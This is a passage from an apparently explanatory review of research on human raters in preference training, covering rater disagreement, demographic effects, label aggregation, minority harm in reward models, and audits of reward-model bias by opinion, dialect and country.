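| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two refusals worded differently | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one prompt, the user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described what it was like to be a server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. The user could have meant either. In another prompt, the user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long.

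*Diverging Preferences* concludes that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not rater errors. This is plausible, but the method can't quite support it. The list of causes doesn't include careless rating, and its "mistakes" category covers errors in the answers that some raters missed or forgave. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts, so a pair with one long and one short answer would probably count as a dispute over length even if one rater had clicked at random. Counting the same features in pairs on which raters agreed would help test the conclusion, because those pairs also often contain one long and one short answer.

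The same paper reports that standard reward models favour one answer nearly as strongly when raters disagree about a pair as when they agree. This would do little damage if the disagreements were mostly mistakes, since raters would share one underlying preference, but if they come from taste or values, the reward model's scores fail to show a real division among raters.

### Tests that separate the causes

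Each explanation makes different predictions about what happens when a researcher collects more labels.

| Cause | The same rater judges the pair again | Raters from the same group | The rater's earlier labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | Often changes their choice | Agree no more than raters from different groups | Don't predict their next choice |
| Ambiguous prompt | May read it differently | Usually agree no more | Predict little |
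| Personal taste | Mostly chooses the same answer | Agree no more | Predict their next choice |
| Values shared by a group | Mostly chooses the same answer | Agree more | Predict their next choice, as does the group |

The simplest way to test whether disagreement is noise is to have raters judge the same pairs again. InstructGPT's 73% agreement rate, for example, would arise if all the raters had the same preferences but each made mistakes on 16% of pairs, or if nobody made mistakes but every pair divided the pool 84 to 16. On a second rating, raters would match their own earlier choices 73% of the time in the first case and every time in the second. A result in between would show how much of the disagreement is stable.

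Developers seldom pay for the same judgement twice, so there is little evidence of whether raters are consistent with themselves. The research on harmful prompts described earlier showed that inconsistent raters can change majority verdicts. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to PRISM, provides a little evidence of stability. It had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the part of each participant, and GPT-4o matched the participants' judgements far less well than the participants matched their own.

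*PRISM-X* also tested whether people's earlier ratings predict what they will like later. Two years after PRISM, 530 of its participants from 52 countries returned to talk to four models without knowing which was which. One had learned from everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and another had also learned a separate adjustment for each participant. Participants preferred both to a generic model, but the individual adjustment improved only marginally on pooled training.

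If people's preferences were very different and easy to learn, the gain should have been larger. Preferences may be mostly shared, or there may have been too little data to find the differences. PRISM's typical participant supplied only 19 comparisons, between answers limited to about 50 words, and two years had passed. Kirk, Liu and colleagues also point out that a pooled model can adapt to people through their prompts, because people with different preferences tend to ask different things.

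### How well demographics predict a rating

Whether raters disagree because of personal taste or group values affects whom a developer should hire. If a rater's age, gender or race predicted their labels, a developer could represent the public by hiring the right mix of people. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such traits predict labels, using 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people in the United States, who had judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, with the kind of output layer reward models use, to predict the rating a particular person gave a particular text. They compared versions that received only the text with versions that also received the person's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identifying number, or both.

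When the model predicted how raters in its training data would judge new texts, demographics improved the predictions somewhat, and each rater's identifying number improved them much more. Demographics added nothing once the model had the identifying number. For raters the model had not seen, demographics made almost no difference.

The small gain from demographics came mainly from people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the data, so that it identified them just as the identifying number did. There was no consistent gain for people with common combinations. If the model had learned how groups such as older women with degrees tend to rate texts, it should have done better on the common combinations, for which it had the most examples.

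Raters' identifying numbers helped predict their ratings, which is evidence against pure noise, because random slips can't be predicted from a person's earlier ratings. But this doesn't show that people ranked the texts differently. Most of the ratings were on a scale from 1 to 5, and a model can predict someone better just by learning that they rarely use the top of the scale, as Raj's work on PRISM showed. Having raters compare two answers removes this problem, but none of the five datasets used such comparisons.

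*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) takes a more favourable view of demographics, based partly on the same data. Its model sends each rating through different parts of its network depending on the rater's demographics. On 107,620 comments rated for toxicity by more than 17,000 people, it predicted ratings better than every other model tested, for every demographic group. It also did well on two other datasets with a lot of disagreement, but not on a chatbot safety dataset, where demographics had little influence and a model given them as plain text did best.

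This is weaker evidence about demographics than it appears, because the model also received each rater's identity, and on four of the five datasets, 85% to 92% of the raters appeared in both training and testing. The toxicity data is a better test because the overlap was only 40%, and the model did best there. Even so, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from demographics rather than the network's design. Orlikowski and colleagues also acknowledge an earlier study in which demographics improved predictions and rater identity made them worse.

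More recent data shows little difference between groups even on average. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) collected about 23,000 judgements from 550 people on everyday dilemmas, such as whether a frightened manager should admit their fear to a worried team. It measured how often each group chose the more empathetic, assertive, impulsive or emotionally controlled action. Excluding the few participants who were neither male nor female, no two age groups, genders or nationalities differed by more than six percentage points on any of the four measures.

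Most of these raters were American or English, so the study had little chance of finding large cultural differences. The figures are also averages over many dilemmas. If one group chose the empathetic action in half of the dilemmas and another group chose it only in the other half, both would average 50% but disagree on every dilemma.

### What this means for balancing a pool

Raters' groups can affect what a reward model learns even when they don't help predict individual raters' preferences. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of group one prefer answer a to answer b, while group two is evenly split. Guessing that every rater prefers a is right 55% of the time. Knowing each rater's group doesn't improve on this, because no other guess does better in either group. But a reward model trained only on group one's labels learns a reward gap of 0.41 between the answers, while one trained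 only on group two's learns no gap. So the failure to predict individuals in *Beyond Demographics* doesn't show that pool composition has no effect.

This example suggests that balancing a rater pool is a limited remedy. A pool with 90% of its members from group one would give option a 59% of the labels, and a balanced pool would give it 55%, a difference of four points. But with 40 raters, about as many as OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, chance typically moves the share by about eight points. Balancing the groups barely reduces this because most of the variation among raters is within groups. With 1,000 raters, the typical movement falls to 1.6 points. A developer who wants to represent a population would usually gain more by sampling many people from it, and limiting how much each one labels, than by perfecting the demographic mix of a small team.

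The case for balancing is stronger on subjects that directly concern a group. Orlikowski and colleagues cite research in which demographic effects seem strongest when the content relates to the rater's identity, such as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic text. They also cite work on sexism in which raters' attitudes to the subject mattered more than their demographics. A developer could survey raters about such attitudes, as PRISM did with questions about values, and check whether the pool covers the range found in the population. Census categories are easier to collect, but a pool that matches the census on age, gender and ethnicity can still be unrepresentative on religion or politics.

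### Dissent about facts and dissent about values

The same 70/30 split can call for different responses depending on the question. If five raters independently judge a factual claim and each has a 70% chance of being right, their majority is right 84% of the time, and adding raters brings that figure closer to 100%. Averaging works in this case, as its defenders say. But if the claim concerns a common misconception and each rater has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 32% of the time and gets worse as the pool grows. The dissenter may be the only one who knows the subject, so the remedy is to check the claim or ask a specialist.

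When people disagree about values, adding raters gives a more precise estimate of the split but not a more correct answer. Someone who wants a religious reply to a bereavement, for example, hasn't made a mistake that a larger pool would cancel out. The developer has to decide whether the model should follow the majority, vary its answers, ask the user or stay neutral, and can't make that decision from the labels alone.

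Many prompts invite disagreement about both facts and values. One prompt in MultiPref was a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one of the answers was a refusal to suggest any. Raters could disagree about whether such discipline works, which is a factual matter, or about whether it is wrong even if it does, and their labels would look the same in either case. Community Alignment includes the rater's written reason for 44% of its comparisons, which at least lets a developer find out which kind of disagreement it is before averaging the labels.

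## Experiments that change the raters or the labels

The most direct way to measure a rater pool's effect is to change the pool, keep the rest of training the same and compare the trained models. A researcher can also keep the raters and combine their labels differently. Some experiments of each kind use real people, while others use programs that imitate raters.

### Training on one group's ratings

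Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, ran both kinds of experiment with real people. They recruited 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each participant rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each quality. On average, about three people rated each of the 1,761 answers.

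The paper reports that men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages are differences in odds, so the gaps are smaller than they sound. If 40% of women agreed that an answer was toxic, the paper's regression would predict that about 35% of otherwise similar men would agree. If 40% of White participants agreed that an answer was emotionally aware, it would predict about 49% for Black participants. In a separate comparison on emotional awareness, if 40% of liberals agreed, it would predict 46% for conservatives.

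To see whether such differences carry over into a trained model, Ali and colleagues used DPO to fine-tune a separate model on each group's ratings, with the same number of ratings per group. They repeated this with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then gave each answer a toxicity score from 0 to 1 and a yes or no for emotional awareness.

| Ratings used for training | Quality | Average difference between the trained models |
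|---|---|---|
| Women's rather than men's | Toxicity | 0.035 lower |
| Liberals' rather than conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher |
| White rather than Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher |

The paper's introduction gives these differences as 3.4, 5.0 and 4.7 percentage points, all statistically significant. Each model's score on the other quality did not change significantly, so the groups' ratings had fairly specific effects.

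In each case, the model trained on the stricter raters' ratings scored better. Women, for example, were more likely to call an answer toxic, and the models trained on their ratings were less toxic. A uniformly stricter standard would not explain this, because DPO uses only which of two answers was rated better. If one group had rated every answer a point higher than the other did, the training pairs would have been the same.

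The groups may have ranked some answers differently, but the way the pairs were built could also matter. In each pair, the accepted answer is the one with the higher rating. Someone who rated five of the 1,761 answers would seldom have rated two answers to the same prompt, so many pairs probably compare ratings from different people. Differences in how people use the scale would then look like differences in preference.

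### How much the group differences show

Training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, and the women's and men's models differed by about a seventh of that amount. Emotional awareness rose by only 0.083 with training on everyone's ratings, so the gaps of 0.046 and 0.049 in that score were more than half of the effect. These comparisons are rough because the full dataset was larger than any group's.

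The scores also depend on how GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with its ratings 85% of the time, but they may have overlooked the same things. If Black participants value a kind of answer that GPT-4o-mini doesn't rate as emotionally aware, a model trained on their ratings could suit them better and still score lower. The experiment therefore shows that the models behave differently, but not that White participants' ratings produce a more emotionally aware model. Testing that would require people from both groups to rate both models.

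Another weakness is that all seven models learned from the same sets of ratings. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the result is a quirk of one model, but it could still be a quirk of the data. The 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. If the answers each participant rated were drawn at random, those ratings would cover about 570 of the 1,761 answers, and only a third of those 570 would also appear in an equally large set of ratings from White participants. The two training sets therefore differed in their answers as well as their raters.

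A useful control would be to split the White participants at random into two equal sets, train on each and compare the resulting models. Ali and colleagues report no such control, so it is hard to say how much of the difference would also appear between two sets of similar people. They did test the models on MMLU, an exam in general knowledge and reasoning that has little to do with the ratings. Single models' scores differed by up to 2.9 points depending on which of two opposing groups had supplied the ratings, but the average difference over seven models was below one point in all three comparisons. This suggests that random variation between training runs largely cancelled out, but it is little evidence of how much the choice of participants matters.

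People in the same group often disagreed with each other. The paper measures this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. For toxicity, alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and it was 0.38 among both women and men. A model trained on women's ratings therefore still averaged over people who disagreed, much as an ordinary reward model does. Without an alpha for women and men together, it isn't clear whether women agreed with other women any more than with men.

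The choice of prompts probably made the differences larger than they would be in ordinary use. Ali and colleagues used keywords to select prompts about gender from collections designed to provoke harmful or biased answers. A model without safety training wrote the responses, sometimes with instructions to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as a Republican voter. The researchers also chose which quality to test for each pair of groups by checking where the groups' ratings differed. An experiment on travel advice would probably find smaller effects. An experiment with prompts about race might find a larger gap between models trained on Black and White participants' ratings, since the researchers chose none of these prompts for that subject.

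### Keeping, averaging or voting on the ratings

In a second experiment, Ali and colleagues used the whole rater pool and combined its toxicity ratings in five ways. The paper doesn't give the sizes of the training sets, so the label counts below are estimates based on the size of the dataset.

| Labels used in training | Approximate number of labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
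| The mean rating for each answer, rounded | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| The most common rating for each answer | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each answer | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which all raters agreed | 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking a majority vote. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that voting suppresses minority perspectives. But keeping every rating also supplied about three times as many labels as voting, and about twenty times as many as requiring full agreement, because raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers. The poor result for requiring full agreement may be largely due to its very small training set.

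Averaging reduced toxicity 45% more than voting did. The amount of data can't easily explain the difference, since both methods give one label per answer. A likely reason is that three people using a five-point scale often produce no majority. If they rate an answer 1, 4 and 5, for example, there is a three-way tie, and the researchers broke such ties at random. The "majority" label is then one person's rating, while the mean uses all three. This would also explain why voting did little better than using one rater throughout.

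The experiment is therefore better evidence for averaging than against it. Even when a developer keeps every rating, DPO combines them into a single policy, so training still averages away the disagreement. The toxicity score also doesn't measure how well a model reflects its raters. A method that reduced toxicity further than the raters wanted would still score best.

How the developer handled the ratings affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did. Averaging the ratings instead of voting changed toxicity by 0.071, twice the gap between the women's and men's models. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the full five-point scale, but by only 0.198 when the researchers converted the ratings to "agree" or "disagree" and dropped the neutral ones. Part of that difference may again come from having fewer ratings.

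### Confident scores on contested pairs

*Diverging Preferences* compared reward models trained on majority labels with those trained on individual labels by looking at how confident the models were. It also traced most disagreements between raters to things like length and format.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, some on the majority label for each pair and others on every rater's label as a separate record. They tested the models on about 500 new pairs from each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The table shows the average probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the answer the reward model scores higher, so it can't fall below 50%. It measures the model's confidence, not its accuracy.

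| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, every label | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on the winner | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most raters called it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Raters disagreed | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Each answer had a rater who strongly preferred it | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

On MultiPref, the reward models were about as confident on contested pairs as on agreed ones. Training on every label lowered their confidence by a similar amount on both kinds of pairs. On HelpSteer2, they were slightly less confident on contested pairs. The last row covers only about 70 pairs in each dataset, so small differences there may be due to chance.

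This is consistent with the mathematical result that a reward model trained on every label should predict an even split when raters divide evenly, because that result applies to pairs with plenty of labels in the training data. For a new pair, the reward model has to predict from the text how people would divide. Its low confidence on ties suggests that it can detect when two answers are similar, but it seems much less able to predict when people will disagree about which of two very different answers is better. For example, if most raters in the training data preferred longer answers, it may confidently favour a long answer even on a prompt where many people want a short one.

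The 2025 version of the paper tests this more directly by taking one pair that strongly divided the raters and one that did not, then guessing that the pair with the smaller reward gap is the contested one. Random guessing would be right half the time. With the reward models trained for the paper, this method was right only 44% to 49% of the time. Two larger public reward models, trained on different data, did no better on MultiPref. The method was right 49% of the time with Skywork, which has 27 billion parameters, and 40% with Nemotron, which has 70 billion.

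Training on every label also didn't make the reward models better at predicting individual raters' choices. On MultiPref, accuracy was 64.8% with every label and 66.3% with majority labels. On HelpSteer2, it was 67.8% with every label and 68.3% with majority labels. This is compatible with the larger drop in toxicity in Ali and colleagues' experiment, because the two studies measured different things. Ali and colleagues also used much smaller datasets, so extra ratings could have made more difference.

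An AI judge had the same weakness, naming a winner about as often on MultiPref's contested pairs (74%) as on its agreed ones (73%). When raters disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge chose the compliant answer in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. A developer who replaced human raters with this judge would usually settle such disputes in favour of compliance, and the labels would not show that people disagree about them.

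### Why one reward model cannot fit two groups

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a theorem and then simulated raters to study what happens to a small group as its share of a mixed pool changes, which the experiments above don't show.

The theorem builds on the weighted average described earlier, in which each group counts by its share of the pool. Suppose 80% of raters belong to a group that prefers answer a to answer b 90% of the time, and the other 20% belong to a group that prefers it 10% of the time. The pooled rate is 74%, which is 16 points from the majority's rate and 64 points from the minority's. With two groups, the distance between the pooled rate and one group's rate equals the difference between the two groups' rates multiplied by the other group's share of the pool.

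In this example, the pooled reward gap is 1.05, while separate reward models would learn gaps of 2.20 for the majority and −2.20 for the minority. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that such a mismatch carries over to the policy. They compare the shared policy with one trained for a single group, and score both by that group's own reward minus the KL penalty. The shared policy falls short by at least

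C × ε × (1 − the group's share of the pool).

Here ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With only two groups, ε is the distance between their preferences. The constant C depends partly on the features the reward model uses and grows as the KL penalty weakens. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward that is a linear function of fixed features.

The paper's "impossibility result" is less damaging to RLHF than its name suggests. It compares one shared policy with a separate policy for each group. If two groups want different answers to the same prompt, no single policy can be ideal for both, whether it is trained with one reward model, several or none. The theorem therefore doesn't show that using one reward model is worse than other ways of training a shared policy. It also gives only a minimum for the loss, which could be very small in practice.

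### Skewed pools of simulated raters

In their first experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues used simulated raters to train GPT-2 to write film reviews. One group of raters, which supplied 80% of the preference data, preferred positive reviews, and the group that supplied the other 20% preferred short ones. The policy trained with a standard reward model wrote very positive reviews, but they were longer than the minority wanted.

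These preferences didn't conflict, since the majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about tone. Suppose each group chooses at random when it has no preference. If two reviews differ only in tone, the positive one gets 90% of the labels, which gives a reward gap of 2.20. If they differ only in length, the shorter one gets 60%, for a gap of 0.41. The reward model still favours short reviews, but it rewards a positive tone more than five times as strongly. In the experiment, the paper's method, which trains the policy for whichever group is worst off, produced reviews that were both positive and short. The minority had therefore missed out on short reviews that would have made little difference to the majority.

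The second experiment used GPT-4 to play users from two groups with different preferences. The researchers varied the ratio of majority to minority users, trained a single reward model at each ratio and measured how often it correctly predicted each group's choices. The last column is an average calculated from their results, with each group weighted by its share of the pool.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Accuracy for the whole pool |
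|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Most of the drop in accuracy for the minority had occurred by the time the ratio of majority to minority raters reached 2:1. At that ratio, the minority made up a third of the pool, but the reward model predicted its choices no better than a coin toss would. At 10:1, the model was wrong about the minority more often than it was right. Its accuracy for the whole pool was still about the same as at 1:1, so a developer who tested it on new labels from the same pool would have seen nothing unusual.

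Chakraborty and colleagues also trained policies with these reward models, starting from the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu 2, and repeated the experiment with two other pairs of groups. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers with the starting model's from each group's point of view. With equal groups, the policies won 52% to 54% of comparisons for the second group in each pair. When that group was outnumbered 10:1, they won only 45% to 46%, so training made the model slightly worse for the minority. The policies still won 54% to 56% for the majority. Each result is fairly weak on its own, because the test used only 50 prompts and chance typically moves a win rate by about seven points. But the minority's win rate fell in all three pairs.

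### Raters the reward model had not seen

The accuracy figures from these skewed pools help interpret OpenAI's test of InstructGPT's reward models, which is some of the best evidence that preferences learned from some real people can predict other people's choices. Reward models trained on four of five groups of raters correctly predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters in the training data. Raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the reward models predicted an unfamiliar rater's choices almost as well as another rater's choices would have.

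OpenAI also asked its second, unscreened group of raters to compare the finished models, and these raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 by about as much as the original raters did. InstructGPT was better at following instructions and made up facts less often, and most people probably value both. Labels from about 40 people seem to have been useful to many others on qualities like these.

The test could not show what happens when a whole kind of rater is missing. Each training set still included about four fifths of the raters, so a minority view could easily have appeared in both the training set and the group left out. The test also could not show the effect of the screening, because all of these raters had passed it.

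A single accuracy figure can also hide poor accuracy for a minority of raters, as it did in the simulated 10:1 pool. Suppose the reward model was right 72.4% of the time for nine tenths of the held-out raters, but only 45% of the time for the rest. Its overall accuracy would be 69.7%, almost exactly what OpenAI measured. A slight drop in accuracy for every rater would give the same result. Reporting accuracy for each rater would help distinguish these cases, and so would choosing which raters to hold out based on their views instead of dividing the pool into five groups.

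### Simulated groups and real ones

Simulated raters make it easy to measure the harm to a minority, because the researcher knows what each one prefers and can set the mix exactly. But simulated groups are much more uniform than most real ones. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, an algorithm that used only the users' choices had put every user in the right group after four rounds. The low agreement within Ali and colleagues' groups suggests that it would be much harder to sort real people by gender or politics this way.

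Choosing the majority's preferred answer can harm a minority more when each group is uniform. If all of the majority prefer answer a and all of the minority prefer answer b, choosing a suits nobody in the minority, while b would suit all of them. If instead 55% of the majority and 45% of the minority prefer a, choosing a suits 45% of the minority, and switching to b would raise that only to 55%. The simulated results are therefore probably close to a worst case for broad demographic groups. They may be more realistic for people who share a firm conviction, such as those who want religious advice after a bereavement.

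The evidence for each of the main findings comes from different kinds of rater:

| Finding | Who supplied the labels | How the researchers judged the result |
|---|---|---|
| Training on different groups' ratings changes the model | Real people | GPT-4o-mini's scores |
| Averaging ratings reduces toxicity more than voting | Real people | GPT-4o-mini's scores |
| Reward models are confident on contested pairs | Real people | The reward models' scores, sorted by how far raters agreed |
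| Reward models can predict unfamiliar raters' choices | Real people who passed a screening test | Those raters' own choices |
| A preference that nobody opposes can get lost | A program following fixed rules | Measures of tone and length |
| A reward model can be wrong about a minority more often than right | GPT-4 | GPT-4's choices |

The evidence that a mixed pool can leave a minority worse off than before training comes from simulation. Ali and colleagues used real people, but compared models trained entirely on one group's ratings with models trained entirely on another's. To test the effect of a minority's share, researchers could keep the total number of ratings fixed, vary the proportion from each group, and ask new members of both groups to judge the trained models. Repeating this with random groups of the same sizes would show how much of any difference was due to chance.

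## What audits of released models show

Few people outside an AI company can find out who rated a model's training data, and fewer can retrain the model with different raters. But outsiders can audit a released model by giving it chosen inputs and recording which answers it writes or scores highly. Audits cover models that people use, whereas most controlled experiments use models built for the purpose. But an audit alone can't separate the raters' effect from that of the starting model, the candidate answers or the training method.

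### Reading opinions from rewards

A reward model can score each possible answer to a survey question. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared such scores from seven open reward models with people's opinions to see whose they matched. The opinions came from PRISM and from OpinionQA, a set of 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of Americans, with the answers broken down by 60 demographic groups.

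Elle gave each reward model a question, the list of choices and one choice as the answer, then repeated this for every choice. A softmax turns the resulting scores into shares:

share of choice c = e^(r(c)) / (sum of e^(r) over all the choices).

With two choices, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. With four choices that score 2, 1, 0 and 0, the shares are 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. Elle treated these shares as the reward model's opinion and measured their distance from the shares of people who picked each choice. To calculate agreement, Elle divided each distance by the largest possible distance, subtracted the result from 1, and averaged over all questions, so 1 is a perfect match. When the choices form a scale, the distance also depends on how far apart they are, so mistaking "very likely" for "somewhat likely" adds less distance than mistaking it for "not at all likely".

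Agreement varied more between reward models than between demographic groups. On PRISM, agreement with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 for Beaver, from the Safe RLHF project, to 0.930 for the larger of two Pythia models from OpenAssistant. A model that had high agreement with one group usually had high agreement with the others.

Agreement depends partly on how far apart a reward model's scores are, so high agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the model shares people's opinions. Suppose 40% of people pick the first of four ordered choices, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth. A reward model that scores all four equally, and so has no preference, gets an agreement of 0.83. One that ranks them in the same order as people do, but with gaps so large that nearly the whole share goes to the first, gets 0.67. Elle suggests that more capable models might agree better with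 people, but some of the difference between Beaver and Pythia could instead come from the spread of their scores.

### The same groups come first

The order of the groups was fairly consistent across reward models. Elle ranked the groups by their agreement with each reward model and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average over all pairs of reward models was 0.67 on OpinionQA. It was higher among income groups (0.91), political parties (0.83) and age groups (0.80), and lower for education (0.42), ethnicity (0.30) and US citizenship (0.05). The citizenship figure is less informative because there are only two groups, citizens and non-citizens. An average of 0.05 is what results when five reward models put one group first and two put the other first.

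The reward models' scores best matched the views of people from the American South who had less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 and those who gave their party as "Other" also ranked high on this measure. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

Elle argues that this order matters more than the absolute scores because reward models that rank answers the same way will train the same policy. With a KL penalty, however, the policy also depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

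The consistent order might also arise because some groups spread their answers more evenly than others. A reward model with small gaps between its scores will be closest to the groups with the most even spread, whatever their opinions. In the example above, the reward model that scored all choices equally had an agreement of 0.83 with people who split 40/30/20/10. Its agreement with a group that split 70/20/8/2 would be only 0.64. People with extreme political views may well give more lopsided answers, which would put them near the bottom for every such model. A simple check would be to rank the groups by their agreement with an imaginary reward model that scores all choices equally, and compare that order with the one observed.

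If the order does reflect shared opinions, it is hard to attribute to any one rater pool, because five teams built the seven reward models. The teams might have hired similar raters, but they might also have started from models trained on similar web pages. To attribute the order to the raters, a researcher would need to train copies of one starting model, each on labels from a different pool, and see whether the order of the groups changed with the pool.

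The models differed much more on stereotypes. Elle tested them on BBQ, which includes questions such as who planted a bomb when the text names two suspects but doesn't say which one did it. The right answer in such cases is that there isn't enough information to tell. Beaver never gave that answer its highest score, while the smaller Pythia model strongly favoured it. All of the models did relatively badly on the questions about disabled people. On StereoSet, where each item has a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an irrelevant sentence, two of the reward models favoured the stereotype and three showed no clear preference among the options.

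Elle also tried describing a person in the prompt, for example by telling the reward model to answer as a woman would. This usually failed to bring the scores closer to the group's opinions, and the effect sizes were small (0.06 to 0.15). This is unsurprising because ordinary preference data doesn't identify the rater.

### African American English

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL). They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, each with a better and a worse answer. A program translated the text into AAL using 20 rules, some for grammar, such as dropping "is", and some for spelling words as they sound. They also used 2,365 AAL texts written by people, mostly tweets, each paired with a human-written mainstream English version.

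The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between average scores divided by their spread. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The averages are calculated from each model's published results.

| Test | Average | Range over the 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy when the text is in AAL | −4 points | −7 to −1 points |
| Preference for mainstream English, machine-translated text | 0.68 | 0.44 to 1.03 |
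| Preference for mainstream English, human-written text | −0.07 | −0.65 to 0.34 |

All 17 models were less accurate on AAL, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Some errors concerned safety. One reward model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but preferred the answer "1234" when it was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The preference for mainstream English is much less certain, since it disappeared on average with human-written text. On that text, six models preferred the mainstream version, nine preferred AAL and two showed no significant preference. The three models that most strongly preferred AAL were trained with DPO. Their scores come from comparing two models' probabilities, so the scoring method may have affected their results.

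Both sets of texts have weaknesses. The translation program produced phrases such as "deh owner of deh device", and AAL-speaking linguistics students had rated the output of its spelling rules only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have penalised odd spelling rather than the dialect. The human-written texts are more natural, but most are tweets with no prompt, whereas reward models normally score responses to prompts. Testing the models on mainstream English misspelled to the same degree, without any features of AAL, would help show whether they penalise the spelling or the dialect.

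Writing the prompt in AAL made little difference. The average preference for a mainstream answer was 0.62 after a mainstream prompt and 0.57 after an AAL prompt. These figures again come from machine-translated text. If they hold for natural writing, a policy trained with these reward models would tend to answer AAL speakers in mainstream English.

It isn't clear whether the raters caused any of this. Mire and colleagues ran a dialect classifier on the preference datasets behind 13 of the models and found very little AAL, with average scores of 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.39 for the human-written AAL texts. But these scores describe the text that raters judged, not the dialect the raters speak. If the candidate answers are all in mainstream English, even a pool of only AAL speakers can't express a preference for AAL.

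AAL speakers might not want answers in AAL. Mire and colleagues cite research in which AAL speakers found a chatbot that used AAL less trustworthy than one that used standard English. To test whether the rater pool causes the bias, researchers would need AAL speakers and other raters to judge the same natural answers in both dialects, then train separate copies of the same starting model on each group's labels.

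### Countries

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, an early audit of how alignment affects different countries, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) studied open models built on Llama 2 and Mistral. They collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit and scored answers that named different countries with the Starling reward model, which had no human raters and was one of the seven that Elle later tested. On average, Starling scored 99.4% of other countries below the United States. It also gave higher rewards to an assistant that claimed to come from an English-speaking Western country than to one that claimed to come from the Middle East or Africa.

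Starling's preference labels came from GPT-4, so human raters' national loyalties can't directly explain the bias. It could have come from GPT-4, the starting model or the answers in the dataset. The 99.4% is a share of countries and doesn't measure how large the gaps in reward were. Ryan and colleagues found no sign of the bias in the language model trained with this reward model. This may be because few training prompts led the language model to compare countries, so the reward model's bias had little effect on training.

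The same study shows why it helps to test a model at each stage of training. The models read transcripts of a guessing game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English and had to name the secret word. Before alignment, accuracy was about 5% for Llama 2 and 8% for Mistral, with little difference between dialects. After alignment, the gap between dialects was as large as 17.1 percentage points.

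Most of the gap appeared during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns to imitate example answers. In one case, this step raised Mistral's accuracy by 36.3 points for American English, 27.9 for Nigerian and 20.3 for Indian. Preference training came later and changed much less. Someone who tested only the final model could easily have blamed the preference labels for a gap that existed before preference training.

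Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' answers with survey responses from seven countries on 245 questions. Alignment moved all four chat models closer to American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria, but not relative to opinion in Brazil, Germany or Australia. Only one of the four, Llama 2 Chat, was trained on human preferences. To attribute its shift to its raters, researchers would need the model from just before preference training, which Meta hasn't released, and a second version trained on labels from a different pool of raters.

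### Values inherited from pretraining

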